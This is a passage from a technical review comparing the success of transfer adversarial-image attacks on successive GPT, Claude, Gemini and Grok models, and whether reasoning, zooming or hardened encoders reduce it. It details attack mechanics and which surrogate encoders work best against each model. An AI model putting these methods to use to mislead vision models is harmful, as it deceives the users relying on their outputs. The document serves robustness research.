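Attack success rates against Claude rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two 4.6 models. The difference between older and newer models is even larger at a threshold of 0.5, where two earlier studies measured 3.5% and 6.0% on Claude 3.5, compared with 42.1% and 49.2% for the 4.6 models.

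The success rate on Gemini shows no steady trend. With 1,000 images, it fell by 13 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, then rose by 5 points on Gemini 3.8 Flash. These studies cover only one version of Grok, Grok 4.7, against which M-Attack succeeded with 95% of 100 images and 87% of 1,000.

### Two studies of the models of early 2026

Two studies tested several attacks on the versions between GPT-4o and GPT-6, with 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.5. Wang and colleagues introduced PRAF-Attack, the coarse-to-fine method that also matches features from the encoders' inner layers. Yuan and colleagues introduced FRA-Attack, which adds two filters to FOA-Attack.

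FRA-Attack filters the features of an image's patches. It treats them as a sequence and uses the same kind of transform as JPEG to separate slow variation along the sequence from fast variation. It then matches only the ten strongest fast components, because the slow ones mostly repeat information already in the summary of the whole image.

The other filter acts on the gradient. It multiplies each frequency in the gradient by

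(1 − *d*)^1.5,

where *d* runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest. The team's reasoning is that fine detail in a gradient mostly reflects the quirks of one surrogate.

| Model | Study | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 68.1% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yuan and colleagues | 24.0% | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | 23.4% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
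| GPT-5.4 | Wang and colleagues | 23.0% | 36.9% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 42.1% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 49.2% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | Wang and colleagues | 44.2% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | Wang and colleagues | 52.7% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yuan and colleagues | 42.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Wang and colleagues | 44.2% | 63.0% | 81.3% |
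| Gemini 3 Flash | Yuan and colleagues | 26.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Wang and colleagues | 27.9% | 43.8% | 70.2% |

The two teams' rates for M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 are all within one point of each other, although Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 without its extra target pictures. The low rates on GPT-5.4 are therefore unlikely to be one team's mistake. In contrast, earlier studies' rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o differed by 10 points.

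Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of an older GPT model with a newer one because they tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and threshold. M-Attack's success rate was 45 percentage points lower on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, and PRAF-Attack's was 32 points lower. The relative drop is larger under stricter scoring. At a threshold of 0.8, M-Attack's success rate fell from 22.4% on GPT-4o to 2.1% on GPT-5.4, and PRAF-Attack's fell from 54.3% to 17.7%.

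The same study found higher success rates on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6 for every attack that worked at all, and concluded that updating a model does not necessarily make it more robust. That is right as a general warning, but this pair of models is weak evidence for it because the paper doesn't specify which size of Claude 4.6 it tested. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, M-Attack's success rate was 7 points higher on Opus 4.6 than on Sonnet 4.6, a difference nearly as large as the 8.5-point gap between 4.6 and 4.7. If the study compared a smaller 4.6 model with a larger 4.7 model, the difference in size could explain much of that gap.

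### The newest models

Zhao, Li and colleagues ran the main attacks on six newer models, with 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3. In the last row, M-Attack-V2 adds InternVL3 and DINOv2 to its four CLIP encoders.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% | 10% | 26% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 22% | 31% | 34% | 49% |
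| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 24% | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 45% | 22% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2, six surrogates | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is now among the models that are easy to attack. Its replies to M-Attack-V2's images contained all of the target image's keywords 48% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-6 Astra, so the attack also conveys more of the target image's detail to Claude than to GPT-6 Astra.

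The fall in success rates across GPT versions looks much smaller when comparing the best published attack on each model. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack-V2 has the highest rates on 100 pairs, with 99% for GPT-4o, 100% for GPT-5 and 74% for GPT-6 Astra. The rates for M-Attack are 95%, 98% and 40%. The best attack's rates are closer to what a current attacker could achieve.

### What changed besides the model

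Zhao, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the earlier models' replies and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the newer models' replies. They also queried the earlier models at temperature 0 and the newer commercial models with default sampling.

A stricter judge could lower every success rate, but two results suggest that this didn't cause the fall on GPT models. Yuan and colleagues still used GPT-4o as the judge when they measured the low rates on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-6.1 Sol, as a judge, counted 95% of M-Attack's images on Grok 4.7 as successes, so it can't be very strict in general.

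The third result comes from keyword matching. AttackVLM, which almost never succeeds in these tests, matched at least one keyword in 7% of GPT-4o's replies and about 14% of GPT-6 Astra's. Chance matches became more common, perhaps because the newer judge accepts looser matches or because GPT-6 Astra writes longer descriptions. M-Attack's rate for at least one keyword falls from 82% on GPT-4o to 51% on GPT-6 Astra. After correcting for chance matches using AttackVLM's rates, the fall is larger, from 81% to 43%.

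The 1,000-pair test also changed the keywords. People had labelled only the original 100 targets, so GPT-6 Astra wrote keywords for the other 900. On the 100 targets with both kinds of label, the two sets led to the same decision for 92% of replies when one keyword was enough and 93% when all were required. Overall rates differed by up to 9 points. That matters when the gap between attacks is small, but it is far too little to explain the changes on GPT and Claude.

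Testing GPT-5 at temperature 0 could also have raised its rate relative to GPT-6 Astra's, because an image that misleads a model in most ordinary replies may do so every time at that setting. But the same effect should also have lowered the rates on the later versions of Claude and Gemini. The rate on Claude rose, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of images with Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 and 95% with Gemini 3.8 Flash at default settings.

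The API's reasoning effort was set to "low" for both GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models, so a difference in that setting can't explain the difference between them. However, "low" may allow a different amount of reasoning in each version.

The attack itself may have varied slightly. Yuan and colleagues describe running every attack with momentum, which carries part of the previous gradients into each new step. In a test of their own method on 100 pairs, momentum raised success on Claude Opus 4.6 from 56% to 82%, so it could have exaggerated M-Attack's rise on Claude. But Wang and colleagues used each attack's default settings and still measured 44.2% on Claude 4.6, so most of the rise remains.

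### Old images on new models

FOA-Attack provides the best check on all these differences, because Zhao, Li and colleagues didn't recompute its images for their 1,000-pair test. They used the ones that the attack's developers had released. Jia, Gao and colleagues had reported a success rate of 94.8% on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, presumably the same ones. On the newer models, the released images had these success rates:

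| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% |

The fall in success rates on the GPT models must come from a change in the models or in how OpenAI prepares images for them. The images were fixed, so the cause can't be a different choice of targets, a mistake in running the attack or an unlucky set of crops. The rates on Gemini and Grok also show that the images still work and that the new judge can detect their effect.

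The test didn't include Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sending it the same 1,000 images would be an equally good check on Claude's rise, since Jia, Gao and colleagues had also tested FOA-Attack on Claude 3.5.

### Why GPT's rate fell and Claude's rose

OpenAI and Anthropic could have replaced the vision encoder, changed how images reach it, or trained the models to resist perturbations. Any of these changes may also have made a model more or less similar to CLIP as a side effect. Jia and colleagues note that commercial models differ in their encoders, the modules that connect the encoder to the language model, and their training. Outsiders can observe only the combined effect.

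A larger or more capable language model probably does not explain the fall in success rates on GPT. Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. M-Attack succeeded on 53.8% of images against the smaller model and 51.9% against the larger, while PRAF-Attack succeeded on 86.0% and 85.9%. Size may matter more in other model families. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, M-Attack did 7 points worse on the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, but that difference is still much smaller than the fall on GPT.

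Ordinary differences between models can produce gaps as large as those between versions. M-Attack's success rates on six open models in the same study ranged from 18.9% on Gemma-3-27B to 62.2% on GLM-4.6V. These models use encoders from different families, including CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2. A company that switched encoders could therefore raise or lower M-Attack's success rate by 40 points without trying to defend against it.

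#### Training against perturbations

Training a model to read altered images correctly should make many kinds of attack less effective. On GPT, the attacks fell by very different amounts. These are the success rates on GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra with a threshold of 0.3:

| Attack | Image pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 100 | 9% | 11% |
| AnyAttack | 1,000 | About 41% | 22% |
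| M-Attack | 1,000 | 86.8% | 28% |
| FOA-Attack | 1,000 | 94.8% | 36% |

AnyAttack's success rate fell by about half, while those of M-Attack and FOA-Attack fell by roughly two thirds. SSA-CWA's success rate was already low and did not fall. M-Attack and FOA-Attack use the same three CLIP encoders and the same random crops, so their larger drops may be because GPT's image representations have become less similar to those of the encoders.

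This pattern doesn't rule out defensive training. OpenAI could have trained its models on images made with public code, which would affect M-Attack and FOA-Attack in particular. The rise in success rates against Claude would be harder to explain this way, since Anthropic would have had to make its models less robust.

#### A different encoder or a worse match

In an ablation of PRAF-Attack on 100 pairs, Wang and colleagues removed the matching of inner layers and used only the encoders' final output, as M-Attack does. The success rate fell by 33 points on GPT-5.4 (from 69% to 36%), compared with 25 on Gemini 3.1, 16 on Claude 4.6, 15 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4 on LLaVA-1.6. This suggests that GPT-5.4 is still fairly easy to mislead, but that an attacker needs inner-layer features, which M-Attack doesn't use.

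Adding InternVL3 and DINOv2 as surrogates raised M-Attack-V2's success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, but adding surrogates may help less against Claude. FRA-Attack, which uses only three CLIP encoders, succeeded on 72.9% and 76.8% of images against the two Claude 4.6 models, while PRAF-Attack, which adds InternVL3 and DINOv2, succeeded on 69.2% against an unspecified Claude 4.6 model. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack did better, with 60.8% to FRA-Attack's 44.5%. The methods differ in other ways too, but these results are also consistent with the idea that recent GPT models have less in common with CLIP than recent Claude models do.

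The drop in M-Attack's success rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 overstates how much harder the models are to fool. PRAF-Attack recovered 38 of the 45 points that M-Attack lost. But PRAF-Attack also did better than M-Attack on GPT-4o, so the best success rate still fell from 92.5% to 60.8%. That remaining gap may reflect real robustness, or it may close when someone finds a better surrogate model.

#### Different image processing

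The companies may also have changed how they resize, compress or divide images before encoding them, which could explain both trends. Coarser processing on GPT would remove detail from the perturbation, and finer processing on Claude would preserve more of it.

Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were vulnerable mainly to adversarial images built using encoders with 32-pixel patches, as one would expect if those versions encoded images coarsely. If newer versions encode images more finely, M-Attack's encoders with 14-pixel and 16-pixel patches would also help, and the success rate would rise.

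Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing this. They attacked Claude using a single surrogate, a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches. M-Attack succeeded on 1% of images, M-Attack-V2 on 13% and FRA-Attack on 23%. These attacks still depend heavily on having several surrogates, but the test doesn't show which of the other encoders raise the success rate on Claude.

Repeating the surrogate-pair experiment on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be more informative. If images built on 14-pixel encoders now succeed, Claude has probably changed its encoder or its image processing. If only the 32-pixel pair succeeds, there must be another explanation. To distinguish the effect of the encoder from that of the processing, a team could also save each altered image at several sizes, computing the perturbation separately for each, and look for sizes at which the success rate suddenly changes.

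On present evidence, a change in the encoder or the image processing is the most likely cause of both trends. It explains why the success rates of the same attacks rose on one company's models and fell on the other's, and why the size of the language model hardly matters. The published tests can't distinguish an encoder change from an image-processing change.

### A test that changes the caption as well

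Success rates across GPT versions follow a different pattern under an attack that alters pictures and their captions together. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack, SimVLA, in *On Success and Simplicity*. SimVLA replaces one word of the caption and changes the picture with a budget of only 2, using the open model ALBEF as the surrogate. The team then asked each victim model whether the picture and caption matched.

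| Model | Pairs tested | SimVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5,000 | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5,000 | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5,000 | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000 | 45.2% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 series is more robust than GPT-4.1, whereas M-Attack still succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-5. SimVLA's tests covered only the nano and mini versions of GPT-5, and the two attacks' success rates also measure different things.

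SimVLA's rates are little evidence of how well adversarial images work on their own, because most of the effect probably comes from the caption. In SimVLA's attack on the open model CLIP, with ALBEF as the surrogate, changing only a word disrupted 29% of the correct matches between pictures and captions, compared with 8% for changing only the picture.

A changed word can also make the caption false. If "a dog runs on the beach" becomes "a cat runs on the beach", a model would be right to label the pair a mismatch, but the test would apparently count that as a successful attack. The lower rates on GPT-5 could mean that it is harder to fool, or that it is more likely to overlook a wrong word. A control with altered captions and original pictures would separate the picture's effect from the caption's.

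### Snapshots and silent updates

A company may offer both dated snapshots, such as o3-2025-04-16, and a general name that points to whichever version it currently recommends. If the company redirects that name, a program that uses it will reach a different model without any change to its code.

Zhao, Li and colleagues give the date for o3 but not for the GPT-6 models, and they warn that their success rates may change as companies update the models. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of Gemini 2.5, so a later team that gets a different rate won't know whether it tested the same model.

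Even when a model snapshot's parameters stay the same, the company can change how its service resizes images or filters requests. Such changes matter more for adversarial images than for most tests, because a perturbation may depend on the exact pixels that reach the encoder.

Researchers can check for such changes by sending a small, fixed set of altered images at the start and end of a study and comparing the results image by image. Suppose ten images that used to succeed now fail, and none that used to fail now succeed. If nothing had changed between the two runs, a split that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Sending unaltered photographs too would show whether the model's ordinary descriptions had changed.

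### When a company retires a model

In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues could still query GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and they also queried Claude 4.7. Their comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is especially useful because it is possible only while both models are available. Companies eventually withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat tests on them.

New queries to GPT-4o could also help settle the conflicting results for AttackVLM and AnyAttack. If the original teams kept their altered images, someone could send both sets to the same GPT-4o snapshot and find out whether the images or the scoring caused the gap. After the model is retired, researchers could still use saved replies to check the scoring, but they could not run any test that requires a new reply.

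The retirement of a judge causes a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to score every reply, and a team that replaces it changes the measure as well as the model under test. Saved replies offer a way round this. If *R*(*m*, *j*) is the success rate on model *m* according to judge *j*, the change from an old model and judge to new ones is

*R*(new, new) − *R*(old, old) = [*R*(new, new) − *R*(old, new)] + [*R*(old, new) − *R*(old, old)].

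The first bracket is the difference between the models under the new judge. The second is the effect of changing the judge, measured on the old model's replies. Both include *R*(old, new), which a team can calculate by running the new judge on the old model's saved replies, even if that model is no longer available.

Zhao, Li and colleagues could measure the judge's effect by having GPT-6.1 Sol score the replies that GPT-5 gave to M-Attack's images. If the success rate stayed near 98%, differences in the models and the settings used to query them would explain the whole 58-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If it fell to 80%, the change of judge would account for 18 points of the gap.

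## Reasoning models and transferred perturbations

Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they think before they answer. Longer thinking could help a model notice that something is wrong with a picture, but in most tests on commercial models it has made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate. OpenAI found a modest benefit in its own study, but with older images and a different question.

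### The same attacks with and without thinking

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack on three reasoning models and on a standard model from each of the same companies. The tests used 100 image pairs, a budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Model | Success rate | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 16% | 3% |
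| Claude 3.7 with thinking | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with thinking | 81% | 59% | 17% |

The success rates differ by one to three points, which is well within sampling error. Even if both models in a pair were tested on the same 100 images, a lead would have to be at least six points to be significant at the usual 5% level in a paired test.

The reasoning models' replies contained more of the target's keywords in all three pairs. These gaps could be due to chance or to longer descriptions, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if thinking helped a model reject the target.

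Of the three comparisons, Claude 3.7 with and without thinking best isolates the effect of reasoning, because thinking is a mode of the same model. o1 and GPT-4o are separate models and may differ in other ways.

Zhao, Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only GPT-5's reasoning effort, again with 100 pairs:

| Attack | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 8% | 6% | 7% |
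| FOA-Attack | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| M-Attack | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The largest change from low to high effort is a five-point fall in M-Attack's success rate, and even that is within sampling error. Thinking may still weaken the attacks slightly, since the share of replies with at least one keyword fell from 89% to 80% for M-Attack, from 92% to 88% for M-Attack-V2 and from 90% to 87% for FOA-Attack. With success rates this close to 100%, thinking could reduce the effect of many images without making the attacks fail.

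Yuan and colleagues ran a more sensitive test, with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. Most success rates were far from both 0% and 100%, so they had room to rise or fall.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 23.0% | 49.2% | 45.6% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 27.7% | 51.3% | 51.1% | 30.9% | 34.7% |
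| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 38.8% | 64.5% | 66.7% | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 46.1% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

With thinking, six of the twelve rates rise, five fall and one stays the same. The average change is zero.

Both modes received the same images, so a paired test would be more sensitive than one that treats the results as independent samples. In an independent-samples test, none of the differences would exceed sampling error. If the modes disagreed on 200 of the 1,000 images, a paired test would give a probability of about 1% or less for a chance difference as large as the 3.8-point rise for FOA-Attack on Gemini or the 3.6-point fall for M-Attack on Claude. But these two changes are in opposite directions, and an occasional small difference is to be expected among twelve comparisons.

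The average similarity scores also suggest that thinking changed little. FRA-Attack's success rate on Claude fell by 2.8 points with thinking, but its average score was 0.613 without thinking and 0.614 with it. Some replies probably fell below the success threshold even though the descriptions were, on average, no less similar to the target.

The newest models have had less testing of this kind. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so it is unknown whether longer thinking would reduce the success rates on them, which are already lower. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 with low-effort thinking, and M-Attack still succeeded on 85% of images.

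### Why thinking may come too late

Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these reasoning models reason only in text and have vision components similar to those of their standard counterparts. Yuan and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the attack corrupts the visual evidence before reasoning starts and more reasoning cannot repair it.

Information theory makes part of this argument precise. If the encoder turns a picture *x* into features *z*, and the model produces its answer *y* from those features, then

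I(*x*; *y*) ≤ I(*x*; *z*),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. If the features of an altered dog photograph retain no trace of the dog, no amount of thinking can bring it back.

But the inequality sets only an upper limit. The features may still contain evidence of the dog that a model misses when it answers quickly but might detect if it reasons for longer.

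A toy model shows how thinking could help with some images and hurt with others. Let *m* be how strongly the features favour the true content over its best rival, and suppose that each step of thinking gives a noisy reading of *m* with standard deviation *σ*. If the model averages *k* independent readings and picks the side they favour, its chance of being right is

Φ( *m*√*k* ÷ *σ* ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *m*/*σ* is 0.2, going from one reading to 16 raises accuracy from 58% to 79%. When it is −0.2, because the features slightly favour the elephant, accuracy falls from 42% to 21%.

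Reasoning steps are far from independent, since they all use the same features and build on earlier mistakes, so the true effects should be smaller than they would be with independent steps. Reasoning helps a model read its features more reliably, which is useful only if those features still favour the right answer.

Extended reasoning can also make multimodal models rely more on text and attend less to the image, according to earlier findings cited in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026). An early misreading such as "this is an elephant" could then influence later steps more than the image does.

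### Models that look again

OpenAI's o3 can crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasons. The vision encoder then processes each crop as a new image, so o3 may have new features to work with as well as the original ones.

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on the o3 snapshot of 16 April 2025, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. They sorted o3's responses into three types: no reasoning, simple reasoning and reasoning with zooming. In the zooming example, o3 marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer still resembled the target. The paper doesn't report how often o3 zoomed in, or how often it noticed something odd.

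Zooming may fail to defeat the attack because it closely resembles how the attacker made the image. M-Attack-V2 optimizes a perturbation over ten random crops at each of 300 steps, for a total of 3,000 enlarged views. If o3 enlarges a large part of the picture, the encoder receives a similar view. A much tighter crop might avoid the attack, since it would be smaller than the crops used to make the perturbation.

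The result doesn't isolate the effect of zooming, because the team didn't test o3 with the tool switched off. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-4o is almost the same, at 99%. However, GPT-4o's replies contained all the target's keywords 40% of the time, compared with 23% for o3. Zooming may have removed some of the target's detail, but o3 may also have a different encoder or describe images differently.

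Open models allow a direct comparison with and without cropping. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two small models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT. With cropping on, the model picks the region most relevant to the question, crops it, and answers from both the crop and the whole image.

The team used eight kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, and four adversarial attacks that had full access to the model. The attacks altered only the original picture, and any crop came from that altered picture. This table averages the reported accuracies over both models and four sets of questions, about birds, receipts, documents and everyday photographs containing text:

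| Images | Accuracy without cropping | Accuracy with cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34% | 50% |
| FGSM (a single step) | 28% | 32% |
| BIM (repeated steps) | 28% | 32% |
| PGD (repeated steps) | 21% | 31% |
| C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack) | 28% | 30% |

Models with cropping were still more accurate on average, but their lead shrank from 16 points on unaltered pictures to between 2 and 10 points under attack. Across all twelve kinds of damage and attack, accuracy fell by an average of 26.3% of its original value with cropping and 18.6% without it. The team attributes the larger drop with cropping to the model choosing worse regions when the picture is damaged, which leads to errors in the answer.

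Some of these differences are noisy. The accuracies on the bird questions are all multiples of 2%, so there were probably about 50 questions, and LLaVA-1.5 without cropping scored higher under the BIM attack (64%) than on unaltered pictures (58%). The attacks also differ from transfer attacks in their access to the model. Still, nothing in the results suggests that looking at an altered picture a second time cancels the attack.

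A model may also zoom in but make little use of what it sees. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which most of the improvement from training models to use visual tools came from the model's own abilities, and little from the images the tools returned. If the same is true of o3, its crops might have little influence on the final answer even when they show the original scene more clearly.

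### OpenAI's evidence that thinking helps

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI measured how attack success changed as models in the o1 series thought longer. They didn't train the models against the attacks. They made the models think longer by requesting more reasoning effort, then measured how much computation the models used.

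Longer reasoning helped most clearly against text attacks. In one test, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring any text between two markers, and the attacker filled that space with examples of wrong answers. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks hidden in web pages followed a similar pattern.

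For images, the team asked o1-v, a version of o1 with vision, to classify altered pictures from the untargeted Attack-Bard images of 2023. The prompt included information about the possible labels, and an attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong one.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) read OpenAI's graph as showing that the attack success rate fell from 46% with the least thinking to 39% with the most, so accuracy rose from 54% to 61%. The graph's logarithmic computation axis has no values, so it doesn't show how much more thinking this improvement required.

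Thinking also improved accuracy on unaltered images. The graph's accuracy axis runs from 88% to 93% for the unaltered versions of the same images, and from 72% to 80% for ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for image classifiers. If accuracy on the unaltered versions rose from 88% to 93%, the accuracy gap between unaltered and altered images narrowed only from about 34 points to 32. Much of the improvement on altered images may therefore come from better classification in general, with little from specific resistance to perturbations.

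Zaremba and colleagues say they used special prompting only in the image experiments, and McDonald and colleagues describe those prompts as focusing the model on robustness. The 39% may therefore reflect the prompt as well as the thinking. If the prompt was the same at every level of thinking, it wouldn't explain the decline, but thinking might help less without it.

The difference between text and images fits the idea that thinking comes too late. In the arithmetic test, the model can read both the user's instruction and the attacker's text, and thinking helps it decide which to follow. An adversarial image alters the input the model reasons from, and the model has no clean copy to compare it with.

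### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Both sides tested versions of o1. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against o1, while the Attack-Bard images succeeded 46% of the time against o1-v even with the least thinking. The tests differ in several ways that could also change the effect of thinking:

| | OpenAI's test | The targeted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the perturbation | Move the features away from the original | Move the features towards a chosen picture |
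| Request to the model | Choose a label | Describe the image |
| Help in the prompt | Information about the possible labels | None |
| The attack succeeds if | The label is wrong | The reply resembles the target |

An untargeted perturbation weakens the evidence for the original without necessarily adding strong evidence for anything else. The features might still weakly indicate a weevil, along with several other things. In the toy model, *m* would be close to zero for many such images and still positive for some, so careful thinking could recover a few of them. M-Attack gives the encoder consistent evidence for one other picture, so *m* is probably well below zero for most images.

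The list of labels makes recovery easier because a model given "weevil" as an option can look for a snout and rule out "pizza" and "airliner". If the model is only asked to describe the picture and the features suggest a child eating cake, nothing in the prompt would lead it to check for a weevil.

The criteria also treat partial recovery differently. Suppose thinking leads a model to conclude, "This is probably a dog, although parts of it look like an elephant." In a classification test the model would answer "dog" and the attack would fail, but in a targeted description test a judge might still count the attack as a success because the description mentions an elephant.

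The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but these differences may not be the whole explanation. To find out which differences matter, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for example by asking a classification question about M-Attack's images.

### Hardening the vision encoder

McDonald and colleagues hypothesize, more specifically, that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. One way to create that resemblance is adversarial training, which hardens the model by training it on attacked images.

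The team first tested open models on the Attack-Bard images. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, either immediately in at most 5 tokens (short pieces of text) or after reasoning in up to 500. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000. The table gives accuracy without and then with reasoning:

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | Altered images |
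|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5%, then 82.0% | 38.0%, then 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light, encoder only | 61.5%, then 71.0% | 56.0%, then 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Heavy, encoder and later training | 62.0%, then 72.5% | 62.0%, then 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | None | 63.5%, then 68.5% | 27.0%, then 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | None | 57.0%, then 67.5% | 13.0%, then 18.0% |

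Reasoning helped the two hardened models about as much with altered images as with unaltered ones, but it helped the other three at most about half as much with altered images. Hardening also made a larger difference than reasoning. On altered images, FARE-LLaVA scored 56.0% without reasoning, while ordinary LLaVA scored 44.5% with reasoning. However, hardening lowered the score on unaltered images by 8 points.

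These results support the hypothesis less strongly than the team suggests. It reports that only the hardened models gained significantly on altered images, but it used a strict 1% significance level. At the usual 5% level, the gains for ordinary LLaVA (*p* = 0.042) and Qwen (*p* = 0.013) would also be significant. Delta2-LLaVA gained 11 points and ordinary LLaVA 6.5, and the difference of 4.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 5. With 200 images, the test is too small to show that either model benefits more from reasoning than the other.

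Ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points, which is also close to o1-v's gain of seven. Evidently, a model without a hardened encoder can gain a little from reasoning about these images, as OpenAI found.

#### The InternVL experiment

The better test uses InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model that its developers had trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues hardened its vision encoder, left the language model unchanged, and compared the result with the original. This comparison isolates the encoder's effect, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial product.

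They hardened the encoder with FARE, which trains it to keep the features of attacked images stable. The version in their main result was trained with a budget of 12. To protect accuracy on unaltered images, they gave those images half the weight in training.

The team then asked both versions to classify the Attack-Bard images by choosing from a list of 163 labels. It forced each model to reason for an exact number of tokens before answering, and repeated every test 30 times.

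Thousands of tokens of reasoning improved the original model's accuracy on altered images only slightly, but improved the hardened model's significantly. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list the values. In one example, the hardened model's output mentioned a weevil's snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens and identified the insect. The original model's output mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent, and gave a wrong answer.

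The 30 repetitions don't show how much the gain would vary with another sample of 200 images.

More hardening didn't always make reasoning more useful. Models hardened with a budget of 4 did better on altered images after a single token of reasoning, but longer reasoning added little. The team suggests that hardening had already produced most of the available gain. These models also lost accuracy on unaltered images. Models hardened with budgets above 6 kept that accuracy, and all of them improved on altered images with more reasoning.

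#### Reasoning from another model's description

A further experiment used separate models for perception and reasoning. LLaVA models described the altered images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone, with either low or high reasoning effort. High effort allowed up to 16,000 thinking tokens.

More thinking didn't improve accuracy when the description came from ordinary LLaVA. With descriptions from a hardened model, Claude did better at low effort than o1-v had done with the most thinking.

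One picture showed an American coot, a black water bird. Ordinary LLaVA described it as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and from that description Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high effort. FARE-LLaVA described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" at both settings. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" at low effort and the correct "American coot" at high effort.

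The experiment is an extreme case of text-only reasoning, because Claude never saw the picture. A commercial reasoning model can still use the image's features while it reasons, so it may recover details that a written description leaves out.

#### Stronger attacks and repeated instructions

McDonald and colleagues also attacked the LLaVA models directly, using the models' own gradients. They asked the model to name the shape of an object, such as a soccer ball, and to trust the text if it disagreed with the image. To increase compute, they lengthened the prompt by repeating a sentence such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass" up to five times. They then counted how many steps the attacker needed to force the answer "Cube".

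| Model | Budget of 16, no sentence | Budget of 16, five times | Budget of 64, no sentence | Budget of 64, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
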